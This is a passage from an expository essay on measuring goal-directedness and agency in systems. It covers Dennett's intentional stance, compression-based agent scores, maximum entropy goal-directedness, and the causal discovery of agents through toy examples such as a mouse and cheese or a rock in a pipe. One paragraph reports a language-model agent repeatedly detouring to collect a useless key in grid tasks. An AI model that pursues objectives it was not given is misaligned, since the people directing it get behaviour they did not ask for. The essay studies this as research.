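The framework also covers how attributed beliefs change as the system acts and receives sensor readings. A rational observer would normally track a changing situation by *Bayesian filtering*, updating the probabilities of the possible situations after each piece of evidence. McGregor and colleagues found that the natural rule for their systems is slightly different, and they call it *value-laden filtering*. The system should update on its action and its sensor reading, and also on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, even though it may have.

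They illustrate the rule with two hidden situations. Suppose that a system's first step succeeds with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, the system enters situation X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, the system enters situation Y, where only action B brings success. The system can't tell X from Y, and a second success is worth nothing. Under ordinary updating, the system would conclude that it is probably in X, which favours A. But choosing A gives it a 0.9 chance of at least one success, while choosing B guarantees one. It should therefore act as though it were in Y. A shipwrecked sailor who can't tell whether anyone saw her first flare has the same reason to plan the second as if nobody did.

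In general, if a policy is optimal for an environment at the start, the rest of the policy after any possible series of actions and readings is optimal for the environment updated in this way. An observer can therefore interpret the system throughout as having beliefs that respond sensibly to evidence. The observer can even restore ordinary Bayesian updating by redescribing the environment so that success can occur only once.

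An observer can attribute correctly updated beliefs even to the stuck machine, so such beliefs don't establish real agency. The theorem covers every policy that is optimal among all policies, and the machine's policy is optimal for its testing environment. At each step, the observer can say that the machine believes it has not succeeded yet and still believes that only 6 will work. The absent-minded driver is an exception, because he ought to take the next exit once he has passed the first, but without a memory he keeps tossing his coin.

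### Reading beliefs from internal states

McGregor and colleagues used only outward behaviour. The earlier paper *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) uses the system's internal states as well. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent earns rewards that depend on a hidden state of the world, which it must infer from imperfect signals.

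Biehl and Virgo assign each internal state of a machine a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states. The assignment must meet two conditions. When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, that state's belief must be what Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input. The machine's output in each state must also be the best action given that state's belief.

One example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, interpreted as its probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. It gives output 1 when m is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. If m = 0, the machine is "certain" that the hidden state is 2, and it gives output 1. According to the model, the next hidden state is then equally likely to be 1 or 2. The machine now receives a signal that has probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability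 of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine's own formula also moves m from 0 to 0.25, so its next output is 2.

This brings back something like the inner beliefs of the standard theory, but the observer still supplies their content. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so the real environment plays no part in the test. Their conditions also allow goals tailored to the machine's behaviour. For any deterministic machine, an observer can define the hidden state of the world as a copy of the machine's own internal state, and reward whatever output the machine gives in that state. The beliefs then update correctly and every output is optimal.

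### Attributions that earn their keep

Dennett's answer to the lectern example is that the intentional stance gives us no predictions about the lectern that we did not already have. Everyone knew that it would stay where it was, and Dennett chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, we can often use the stance to learn things that we have no other practical way to find out. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) gives his criterion as whether we can "usefully predict" an object by assuming that it will behave rationally, so the criterion depends heavily on what makes a prediction useful.

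Dennett gave a more exact answer in *Real Patterns*. He printed several frames of 900 black or white dots, most of them showing five black bars obscured to varying degrees by random specks. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A frame with few specks can be described much more briefly as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with a list of exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. When a frame has too many specks, the list of exceptions is so long that mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description.

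He also explained why naming one of the frames "F" and sending that single letter wouldn't shorten the message. The code would have to be able to name every possible frame of 900 dots, which would require names 900 bits long. Tailor-made goals fail to shorten a description for the same reason. A listener who is told "It wants to do exactly what its policy does" still needs a description of the policy.

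Knowing a system's real goal can make its behaviour much easier to predict. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. A large enough arrangement of cells could play chess. Predicting it cell by cell would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who knew that it was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one. That prediction might be wrong, and Dennett accepts some errors in exchange for a short and easy description. Two observers may make this trade-off differently, attribute different beliefs to the same person and disagree about some of what she will do, yet have equally good records in the long run. Dennett says that both patterns are then real and nothing deeper decides between them. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit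 and Celsius scales, which express the same temperatures in different numbers, but Dennett's two observers make different predictions.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no measure of which attributions are better, and suspect that the answer may lie in the limits on what real systems can compute. Dennett's reply needs such a measure. It would have to count the length of the attributed beliefs as well as the goal, and weigh that length against the errors. It would also have to compare the result with the best description of the same system as a device, which is a demanding comparison. When demand is a − bp and each unit costs c, the firm's best price is always

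p = (a/b + c)/2.

This formula gives every price the firm has charged so far, including 7 after the tax, and it is about as short as "maximise profit". The goal becomes the better description only when conditions vary more widely. If demand stops following a straight line, or the firm starts choosing its advertising as well, we need a new formula but can keep the same goal.

Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues have quantified parts of this comparison. In the original market, though, "always charge 6" is the shortest description of both the firm and the stuck machine. Describing the firm as seeking profit becomes useful only when demand or costs change and the firm's price moves with them.

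## Scoring how well a goal explains what a system did

Orseau and colleagues express the comparison that Dennett's reply depends on as a probability, which they calculate from a record of a system's inputs and outputs. They call this probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and on which descriptions the observer considers.

### Weighing devices against goals

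The observer draws up a list of possible devices and a list of possible goals. Each device is a rule that gives the probability of every output after every history. Each goal comes with a system that pursues it but sometimes makes mistakes. Every entry has a weight, which is its probability before the observer looks at the record, and the weights in each list add up to 1. The observer works out how probable each entry makes the recorded outputs, given the recorded inputs, and takes the weighted average for each list. Statisticians call such an average a *mixture*. Let D be the average for the devices and G the average for the goals. If the observer began by thinking an agent and a device equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

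P(agent | record) = G / (G + D).

The better explanation is therefore the list that made the record less surprising. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. By contrast, describing AlphaGo's policy network as a device takes a huge set of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal of winning at the board game Go takes a few words to state.

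In the general theory, a description that is ℓ bits long has weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves it. This creates a difficulty because a program that contains both a goal and a planner is itself a rule from inputs to outputs, so it also counts as a device. An agent's description as a device therefore never has to be longer than its description as an agent plus the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. Agents' planning time would then go unpenalised, and "everything may look like an agent", so they propose a heavier penalty on goals, such as 2^−2ℓ. These changes are sensible, but the system's behaviour doesn't determine how large the penalty should be, and in a close case its size could determine whether the system is classed as an agent.

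### Six paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues used much shorter lists of goals in their experiments. A triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals are reaching the red, green, blue or magenta balloon, each with a weight of 1/4.

A goal-seeker takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all error rates from 0 to 1. If every step has exactly one best move, a record of T moves that includes k best ones has probability

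1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × (1/3)^(T − k),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. Twenty best moves out of twenty have a probability of 1/21. A single mistake lowers this to 1/1,260.

A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. There are six kinds of cell and four moves, which makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible error-free rules. If the triangle has met a situation n times and made a particular move k of those times, the average over devices gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. A move that it always makes in some situation has a probability of 1/4 at first, then 2/5, then 1/2, and so on.

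Each result is a negative log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the record's probability with the sign reversed. A lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 means the record is about 2.7 times as probable under the better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
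| Reached the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, by about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by a disputed margin |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

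The roundabout route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct path to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the wasted steps.

For the path that changed direction, the agent could switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. A switch at step 20, with four goals to choose from, adds a penalty of about 4.4 to the score. Without the option to switch, the agent scored 92.14, and the device would have scored much better. The penalty is needed because an agent that could switch goals without one would fit almost any path.

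The table's figures for the wall-following path are inconsistent. The scores of 20.09 and 45.55 differ by 25.46, but the table gives the device's lead as 17.24. The odds favor the device either way, at about 110 billion to 1 for a lead of 25.46 and 31 million to 1 for a lead of 17.24. The circling path has a smaller discrepancy. Its stated lead of 19.40 implies a device score of 18.08, not 18.01. The formula also gives 18.08 for a loop of four moves, three made six times and one made seven times, so 18.01 is probably a misprint.

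Both explanations fit the random path poorly. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, better than either the device or the agent explanation. The 12 to 1 odds for a device therefore mean only that the device explanation fit less badly than the agent explanation.

These verdicts match what most people would say about the paths, but the experiments are a weak test. The experimenter chose the triangle's moves, so there was no independent fact about the triangle for the method to discover. The short lists also influenced the results. Orseau and colleagues note that someone might describe the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but that goal was not on the list, so the agent explanation lost without that goal being tested. The devices were limited too, because none of them could react to the triangle's position in the grid.

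Simon McGregor, one of the three authors, later helped prove the "no-go theorem" about deterministic policies. In that work, he and his colleagues point out that the 2018 method assumes agents and non-agents are already well-defined classes. If the list of goals has no limits, only the weights could count against an agent explanation.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts a policy than random guessing does. They call this measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), where entropy is a measure of randomness. For each average utility a system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume as little as possible about how the system pursues the goal. These policies give a range of predictions, from a system that ignores the goal to one that pursues it perfectly.

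In a situation s with a single decision, the predicted probability of an action d is

m(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / (the sum of exp(β × U(d′, s)) over all available actions d′),

where U is the expected utility and β measures how strongly the goal guides the choice. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. For a policy with several decisions, each with its own number of options n, the score is

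MEG = the maximum over β of the expected sum of [ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n)],

where the policy itself determines how often each situation and action occurs.

The standard example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Obtaining the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives this move a probability of 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. The expected log probability is then

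0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three main properties. One is that multiplying all utilities by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the score. This matters because utilities have no natural unit. A simpler method that fixed β at 1 would give a perfect cheese-finding mouse a score of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same.

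The minimum score is 0, which a system gets if it chooses entirely at random or cannot affect the outcome. The score reaches its maximum, the sum of ln n over all the decisions, when the system's policy is the only optimal one. A longer or more complicated task can therefore provide more evidence.

Because of the first property, multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change the score either, so, oddly, a mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how likely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and that consistent failure is as hard to achieve by luck as consistent success. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

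### Two experiments beside a cliff

To calculate the score for a policy with many steps, MacDermott and colleagues start with a value of β and work out the behaviour it predicts. If the real policy earns more than the predicted one, they raise β, and if it earns less, they lower it. When the goal is unknown, they also adjust a neural network that represents the utility function. They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them. Wind pushes it one extra square upwards 30 per cent of the time. The goal square is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

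In one experiment they measured optimal policies while making the task easier, by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the stated goal | Score for the best goal the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the stated goal generally fell as the task became easier and success became weaker evidence of a goal, although it rose slightly between three squares and four. The search's score stayed high because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. The policy therefore looked strongly directed at a narrower goal that the experimenters had not set.

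With a single goal square, the search over all goals found a score of 34.3, below the stated goal's 37.8. If it had found the best goal, it would have scored at least 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm may stop at a goal that is not the best, so its result is only a lower limit on the best possible score. A low result might mean that the system has no goal or that the search missed it.

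The other experiment added random moves to a policy. As expected, the scores fell towards zero, but those for the stated goal fell surprisingly fast. With an error rate of only 0.1, the score was 2.4, although no optimal policy in the table scored below 16.8. Searching for any goal that fit the policy still gave 26.1. A likely reason is that in MEG's model, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas a policy with random errors makes them as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Fitting those errors requires a low β, which makes the goal a poor predictor of the rest of the behaviour.

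Orseau and colleagues assume the kind of random error that MEG penalises here, so the two methods could disagree about a system that knows its goal perfectly but has a loose wheel. Neither assumption is right for every system. A person takes more care on a narrow bridge than on open ground, but a loose wheel is equally loose in both places.

### Mistakes and ability

Real mistakes can also have a pattern that neither kind of error describes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids to reach a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key, a pattern that an observer would have missed by treating those moves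 as random slips.

Another grid had two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Because both paths were optimal, a score for reaching the goal square would be the same for either path and would not reveal the preference for the key. With the key present, the model made a slightly larger share of optimal moves (76.0 per cent, against 74.3 without it) but reached the goal less often (in 71.4 per cent of runs, against 75.5).

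A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, mix the two up. They measure instead how far a system uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using imprecise measurements. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so two random ones make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model could reach 17 centimetres by measuring as carefully as it did in a separate test, but reached only 16, it would score 0.5, because 16 is halfway between 15 and 17. Most models did not use their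 abilities fully. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of the task.

This is a better way to compare how hard two systems try, but it does not help detect accidents. If the stuck vending machine can do nothing except charge 6, its profit is always the best its abilities allow, so the formula would give it a full score of 1 in every market, even where it sells nothing. Everitt and colleagues designed their measure for systems whose abilities they could test separately, and it presupposes that the system can be said to try at all.

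### Which goals the observer allows

With MEG, the observer can guard against tailor-made goals by choosing which variables the utility function may depend on and leaving out the system's own actions. If the utility function could depend on those actions, every deterministic policy could get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues note that, for this reason, scoring a language model by the text it produces would reveal little.

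Leaving actions out of the goal is not always enough, because an outcome can carry the same information. In the original market, the vending machine sells exactly 40 units at a price of 6 and at no other price. A goal of selling exactly 40 units therefore fits the machine as closely as a goal of charging 6, even though it is defined only in terms of sales.

The choice of variables can also hide a goal. If a system is strongly directed at something the observer did not measure, its score may be low. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goals that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goals.

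Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make this point in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. The mouse can't get cheese whatever it does, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. MEG therefore gives every policy a score of 0 for cheese, even that of a mouse searching desperately for it. Likewise, the cat at the empty mousehole scores 0 for catching a mouse if the observer's model contains no mouse. An observer who allowed for a small chance of a mouse could give the cat a positive score, but would then be modelling what the cat expects rather than what is in the hole.

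Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no such score measures an objective property of the system, only how well a formal model fits it. Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they describe their definition of agency as relative. Still, two observers who agree on the lists and the weights will calculate the same probability, and some lists may predict what happens next better than others. The scores' dependence on a model is a reason to state the model openly, but it does not make the scores arbitrary.

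MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the distant outcome. This holds provided that the observer considers every utility function over each of them. For example, if a firm's prices affect its owners' holidays only through its profit, the firm must score at least as high for profit as for holidays. An observer can therefore look at profit to find out whether the firm pursues anything at all, without waiting to observe the holidays. But the observer cannot tell from the score whether profit is the firm's final goal or a means to another one.

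A different approach is to ask how many goals a policy would serve. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare two ways of producing a policy at random. In one, they pick a reward function at random and take a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. In the other, they pick the policy directly, with no reward involved. Their score is

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

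Suppose a system can take action A, B or C. A and B both lead to a red room, and C leads to a blue one. If we pick a reward at random, it favours each room half the time, so C gets probability 1/2, and A and B split the rest equally, at 1/4 each. If we instead pick a policy directly at random, each action gets probability 1/3. The score is the first probability divided by the second, which is 1.5 for C and 0.75 for A or B. An action that is the only way to reach an outcome therefore counts as better evidence of a goal.

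Listing all rewards is impractical in larger problems, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate the probability p that a policy came from a random reward, and they score the policy as p/(1 − p). In tests on small problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed where it was, and policies that did so less often tended to score higher. A rock that stays in a pipe would presumably score low, which is correct, but so would a cat that sits still at a mousehole, even though the cat has a goal.

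To favour simple goals, Xu and Rivera also try rewards that are almost zero except in a few places. They mention a more general definition by Vanessa Kosoy, which weighs each utility function by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Using this definition would require searching all utility functions, which nobody can do in practice.

### When few behaviours are possible

Kenton and colleagues object that the method of Orseau and colleagues cannot work when a system has only a few possible behaviours. If the system makes one choice between two options, one bit is enough to describe its whole policy, so no goal can shorten the description.

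The formulas from the grid experiments show this. For a system with two possible actions and one goal to consider, a single best choice has a probability of 1/2 under both the device and the agent explanation, so the observer learns nothing from it. Repeating the choice does not help, because a record of ten best choices in the same situation has a probability of 1/11 under both explanations.

The odds shift toward an agent when the same goal calls for different actions in different situations and the system takes them. Suppose the cheese is on the left five times and on the right five times, and the mouse finds it every time. The agent explanation still gives a probability of 1/11. A device needs a separate rule for each side, and each rule gives 1/6, so together they give 1/36. The odds are now about 3.3 to 1 in favor of an agent. If the ten choices came in ten different situations, each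 with its own rule, the device explanation would give 1/1,024, and the odds would be about 93 to 1.

The objection is therefore right about a single simple choice but not about simple choices in general, because a goal shortens a description only when it replaces many separate rules. Kenton and colleagues want to recognise an agent even when it makes only one binary choice, so they need to see whether its policy changes when the consequences of that choice change.

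MEG does not break down in the same way, but it gives full marks to a simple mechanical rule that always produces the best action. This is because it compares the goal only with random guessing, not with a device. For the same reason, a mouse that makes one perfect choice scores 0.69 nats, or one bit.

Suppose the firm and the stuck vending machine each have eight possible prices: 2, 3, 3.5, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. In the original market, 6 is the only price that maximises profit, so both score ln 8 = 2.08 for profit, the highest possible score. When customers become twice as sensitive to price, the firm moves to 3.5 and scores 2.08 again, while the machine stays at 6 and its score drops to 0.47. The machine still scores above zero because five of the eight prices, including 6, now earn nothing, and a system that was trying to avoid profit would choose one of those five. MacDermott and colleagues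 acknowledge that the score depends on conditions in this way.

### The rock in bits

The other objection is that these methods may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. Whether they do depends on how precisely the rock fits, and a calculation in bits shows why.

Suppose rocks come in 1,024 equally likely widths, one for every millimetre up to 102.4 centimetres, and only one width blocks the pipe. Describing the rock as a device means stating its width, which takes 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024. Now suppose the observer considers 16 equally likely goals, one of which is to block the pipe. Naming that goal takes 4 bits. Anyone who knows the pipe's width can then work out the rock's width, so no more bits are needed. The description by goal is 6 bits shorter, which means odds of 64 to 1 that the rock is an agent.

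The result is different if the pipe has a soft lining and a quarter of all rocks would block it. The device description then needs only 2 bits to account for the fit, while the goal description needs 4, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the rock is a device. Measuring the rock more finely does not change this. The device description needs 10 bits to state the rock's exact width. The goal description needs 4 bits for the goal and another 8 to pick out one of the 256 widths that would work, for a total of 12, which is still 2 bits longer.

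| Share of rocks that would block the pipe | Cost of describing the fit | Cost of the goal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits | 4 bits | Agent, by 64 to 1 |
| 1 in 16 | 4 bits | 4 bits | Undecided |
| 1 in 4 | 2 bits | 4 bits | Device, by 4 to 1 |

Kenton and colleagues are therefore right that a compression score can classify the rock as an agent, but only when the fit is more surprising than the goal is complicated. Most accidents don't meet that condition, and the method will correctly rule them out. However, a valve that a plumber chose for the same pipe receives exactly the same score as the rock, whichever row of the table applies. Watching for longer makes no difference, because neither the rock nor the valve does anything new once the description has given the width, so the gap stays at 6 bits.

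MEG produces a similar result if the observer treats the rock's width as a decision with 1,024 options. A perfect fit then scores 10 bits and a fit of 1 in 4 scores 2 bits. But a rock cannot choose its width. If the observer treats the width as fixed, there is only one option and the score is 0. That score is correct, but only because the observer had already decided that the rock was not choosing anything.

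### Whether a precise fit shows that something chose the rock

A defender of these scores could reply that 64 to 1 is not a mistake. Rocks that fit a pipe to the millimetre are rare, and people who want to stop a leak look for something of the right size. Someone who found such a rock in a pipe would be right to suspect that somebody had put it there.

This is sound reasoning about how the rock got there. Suppose that before measuring the rock, we think there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone selected it to fit. A selected rock is certain to fit, while an unselected one fits with probability 1/1,024. Finding an exact fit moves the odds from 99 to 1 against selection to about 10 to 1 in favour. A looser fit, which 1 in 4 unselected rocks would achieve, would leave the odds at about 25 to 1 against.

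The size of the effect depends on how the observer came across the rock. If an unselected rock has fallen into each of 1,024 pipes along a river, the chance that at least one fits exactly is about 63 per cent, so an observer who inspects them all and reports only the perfect fit has found nothing remarkable. The same applies to goals, because a rock might be exactly the right size to prop open a door, balance a scale or fill a gap in a wall. If the observer would have accepted any of 1,024 such purposes, naming one takes 10 bits, which eliminates the 6-bit lead.

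Selection can also happen without anyone wanting the pipe blocked. A current can wash small rocks through a pipe while large ones never get in, so the rock that stays behind is one that fits. Similarly, the surviving businesses in Alchian's model had suitable prices that nobody had worked out. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as measuring evidence against pure luck. A precise fit is good evidence of that kind, but it does not show whether a plumber chose the rock or a current left it there.

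Even if a plumber did choose the rock, the reply shows that the plumber is an agent, not the rock. The plumber's goal explains why a rock of that width is in the pipe, but the rock is no more able to pursue that goal than it was on the riverbank. If someone fits a wider pipe, a larger rock may appear, but only if the plumber is still there to choose it.

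## Changing what actions do and watching for a new policy

The rock and the valve get the same score because these methods score a single input-output mapping in a single environment. Kenton and colleagues instead examine how the mapping changes when the environment does, because they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their 2023 paper in *Artificial Intelligence* turns this definition into a series of experiments and gives a procedure for working out from the results which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

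### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It has to go left or right without knowing where the cheese is. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right can succeed by arriving there when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is

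0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds with probability 0.30, so right is the better choice. If the experimenter changes 0.9 to 0.1, the two success probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will go left. It should also go left if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
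|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

In the last row the two changes cancel out. An experimenter who made both at once would see the mouse still going right and might conclude that it never adapts, so changing one thing at a time is safer.

The mouse makes only one choice between two options, which is too little for a compression score to be useful, but its change of policy is as easy to see as it would be in a system with thousands of options.

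### Variables and the rules behind them

Kenton and colleagues describe such experiments with a causal model, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. One round of the mouse's task has three *object-level variables*: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The choice affects the position, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese.

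Each object-level variable also has a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side, and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) also uses mechanism variables to study how the strategies of several players depend on one another.

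Researchers who study causation usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others as they were. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, how mountainous a country is doesn't affect the physical law that relates altitude to air temperature. This assumption fails for the mouse, because its policy changes when the ice or the placement of the cheese changes. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from each of those mechanisms to the policy, and arrows of this kind are the first sign of an agent.

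These arrows run the opposite way from the ones between object-level variables. The mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, but the rule for placing the cheese affects the rule by which the mouse chooses. The arrow between the rules is shorthand for ordinary learning, though it can look like causation running backwards in time. An appendix to the paper explains this with a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms. In the first round, the payout rule affects how much the program wins, and in the second round those winnings affect its policy. Leaving the first round's winnings out of the diagram and merging the two rounds produces an arrow from the payout rule to the policy.

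### Changes that the mouse can learn about

Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and can change its policy only between them. It has learned to go right. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left for a single round, the mouse still goes right and finds the cheese only if it slips, which happens a quarter of the time. This is an intervention on an object-level variable, and it doesn't test whether the mouse can adapt.

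If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left in every round from then on, the mouse can learn this and start going left. Changing the cheese's placement in this way is an intervention on a mechanism. The experimenter should measure the mouse's policy only after it has stopped changing, though Kenton and colleagues admit that this would strictly take an infinite number of rounds.

Hammond and colleagues call the lasting change *pre-policy*, because it comes before the mouse settles on the policy the experimenter measures. They call the change in a single round *post-policy*. The definition of an agent concerns only pre-policy changes, so the firm that had already posted its price for the day can still count as an agent.

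### From experiments to decisions and goals

The procedure begins by finding which variables directly affect others. The experimenter picks two variables, holds the rest fixed, varies one and checks whether the other changes. If it does, for even one combination of the fixed values, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. For the mouse, arrows run from the ice and the cheese's placement to the policy. None run the other way, because training the mouse to go left does not change how slippery the floor is.

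The arrows do not yet show what the mouse wants, since it reverses its choice in response to a change in either the ice or the cheese. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the ice from the cheese by cutting a variable off from its effects. The experimenter changes the mechanisms of everything the variable directly affects, so that they no longer depend on it, and lets the mouse learn about the change.

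Cutting something's effects can show whether the mouse values it for its own sake. Suppose a machine delivers cheese with probability 0.9 wherever the mouse is standing. The mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so it has no reason to care about the ice and stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that the mouse valued its position only as a means of getting cheese. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there are no effects to cut, and the mouse's response to where the cheese is placed passes this test automatically.

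The other use is to find out whether the mouse responds because of what its choice causes. Suppose a fan blows the mouse to the right with probability 0.75, whichever way it chose. Either choice then succeeds 70 per cent of the time when the cheese is mostly on the right and 30 per cent of the time when it is mostly on the left. The mouse no longer has a reason to change its choice when the cheese moves, so it stops doing so.

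An arrow between two mechanisms is *terminal* if it remains when the experimenter cuts off the variable at its start, and disappears when the experimenter cuts off the variable at its end. For the mouse, only the arrow from the placing of the cheese to the policy is terminal. The procedure labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if one starts there. It therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision and getting the cheese a utility, but gives the mouse's position neither label. If the experimenter had never cut the position off from the cheese, the procedure would have listed standing on a particular square as one of the mouse's goals.

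Arghal and colleagues ran something close to this experiment on their language model. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, the model picked up the key in every run, compared with 17 per cent of runs in grids without a door. The key was therefore mostly a means to the goal, but the model sometimes picked it up even when it was useless. If those mistakes changed with the key's position, a strict use of the procedure would label the key a utility, because the procedure draws an arrow for any reliable response, however weak. MacDermott and colleagues object to this all-or-nothing verdict because they see agency as a matter of degree.

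### Water that takes the fastest route

The reason for cutting the choice off from its effects is harder to see, since the mouse would count as an agent without that step. Running water shows what would go wrong. Suppose a stream can pass a boulder on the left or the right, with a separate channel on each side leading down to a pond. The hillside tilts so that the left channel is steeper. Water takes 10 minutes to reach the pond by the left channel and 20 by the right, and the stream passes on the left. A landslide then tilts the hillside the other way, which swaps the times and makes the stream pass on the right.

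In the causal model, the tilt is the mechanism that determines the travel time down each channel, and changing it changes which channel the water takes. Someone who stopped the experiment here could say that the stream picks the fastest route to the pond, and that description would have been correct both times.

Suppose the experimenter lays a pipe just below the boulder that carries water from both sides into the left channel. The side no longer affects the travel time. If the hillside tilts again, the water will still change sides, because gravity acts on it at the boulder regardless of what happens further down. The response does not depend on the effects of the route, so the arrow is not terminal and the procedure does not count the route as a decision. A hiker hurrying to the pond who knew that both paths joined just below the boulder would have no reason to change sides.

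Crossing the pipes would also distinguish the stream from the hiker. If the left side led to the right channel and the right side to the left, a hiker who knew this would switch sides to stay on the faster route. The water would still take the lower side and need 20 minutes. This is the same experiment as crossing the torpedo's steering wires.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines an agent using changes like the crossed pipes, without cutting. A variable counts as an agent for a utility function if its mechanism gives a best response under every setting of the other mechanisms. By this condition alone, every variable would be an agent for a constant utility function, which is the zero-reward problem again. The definition therefore also requires the policy to differ between at least two settings, and the stuck vending machine fails this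 requirement.

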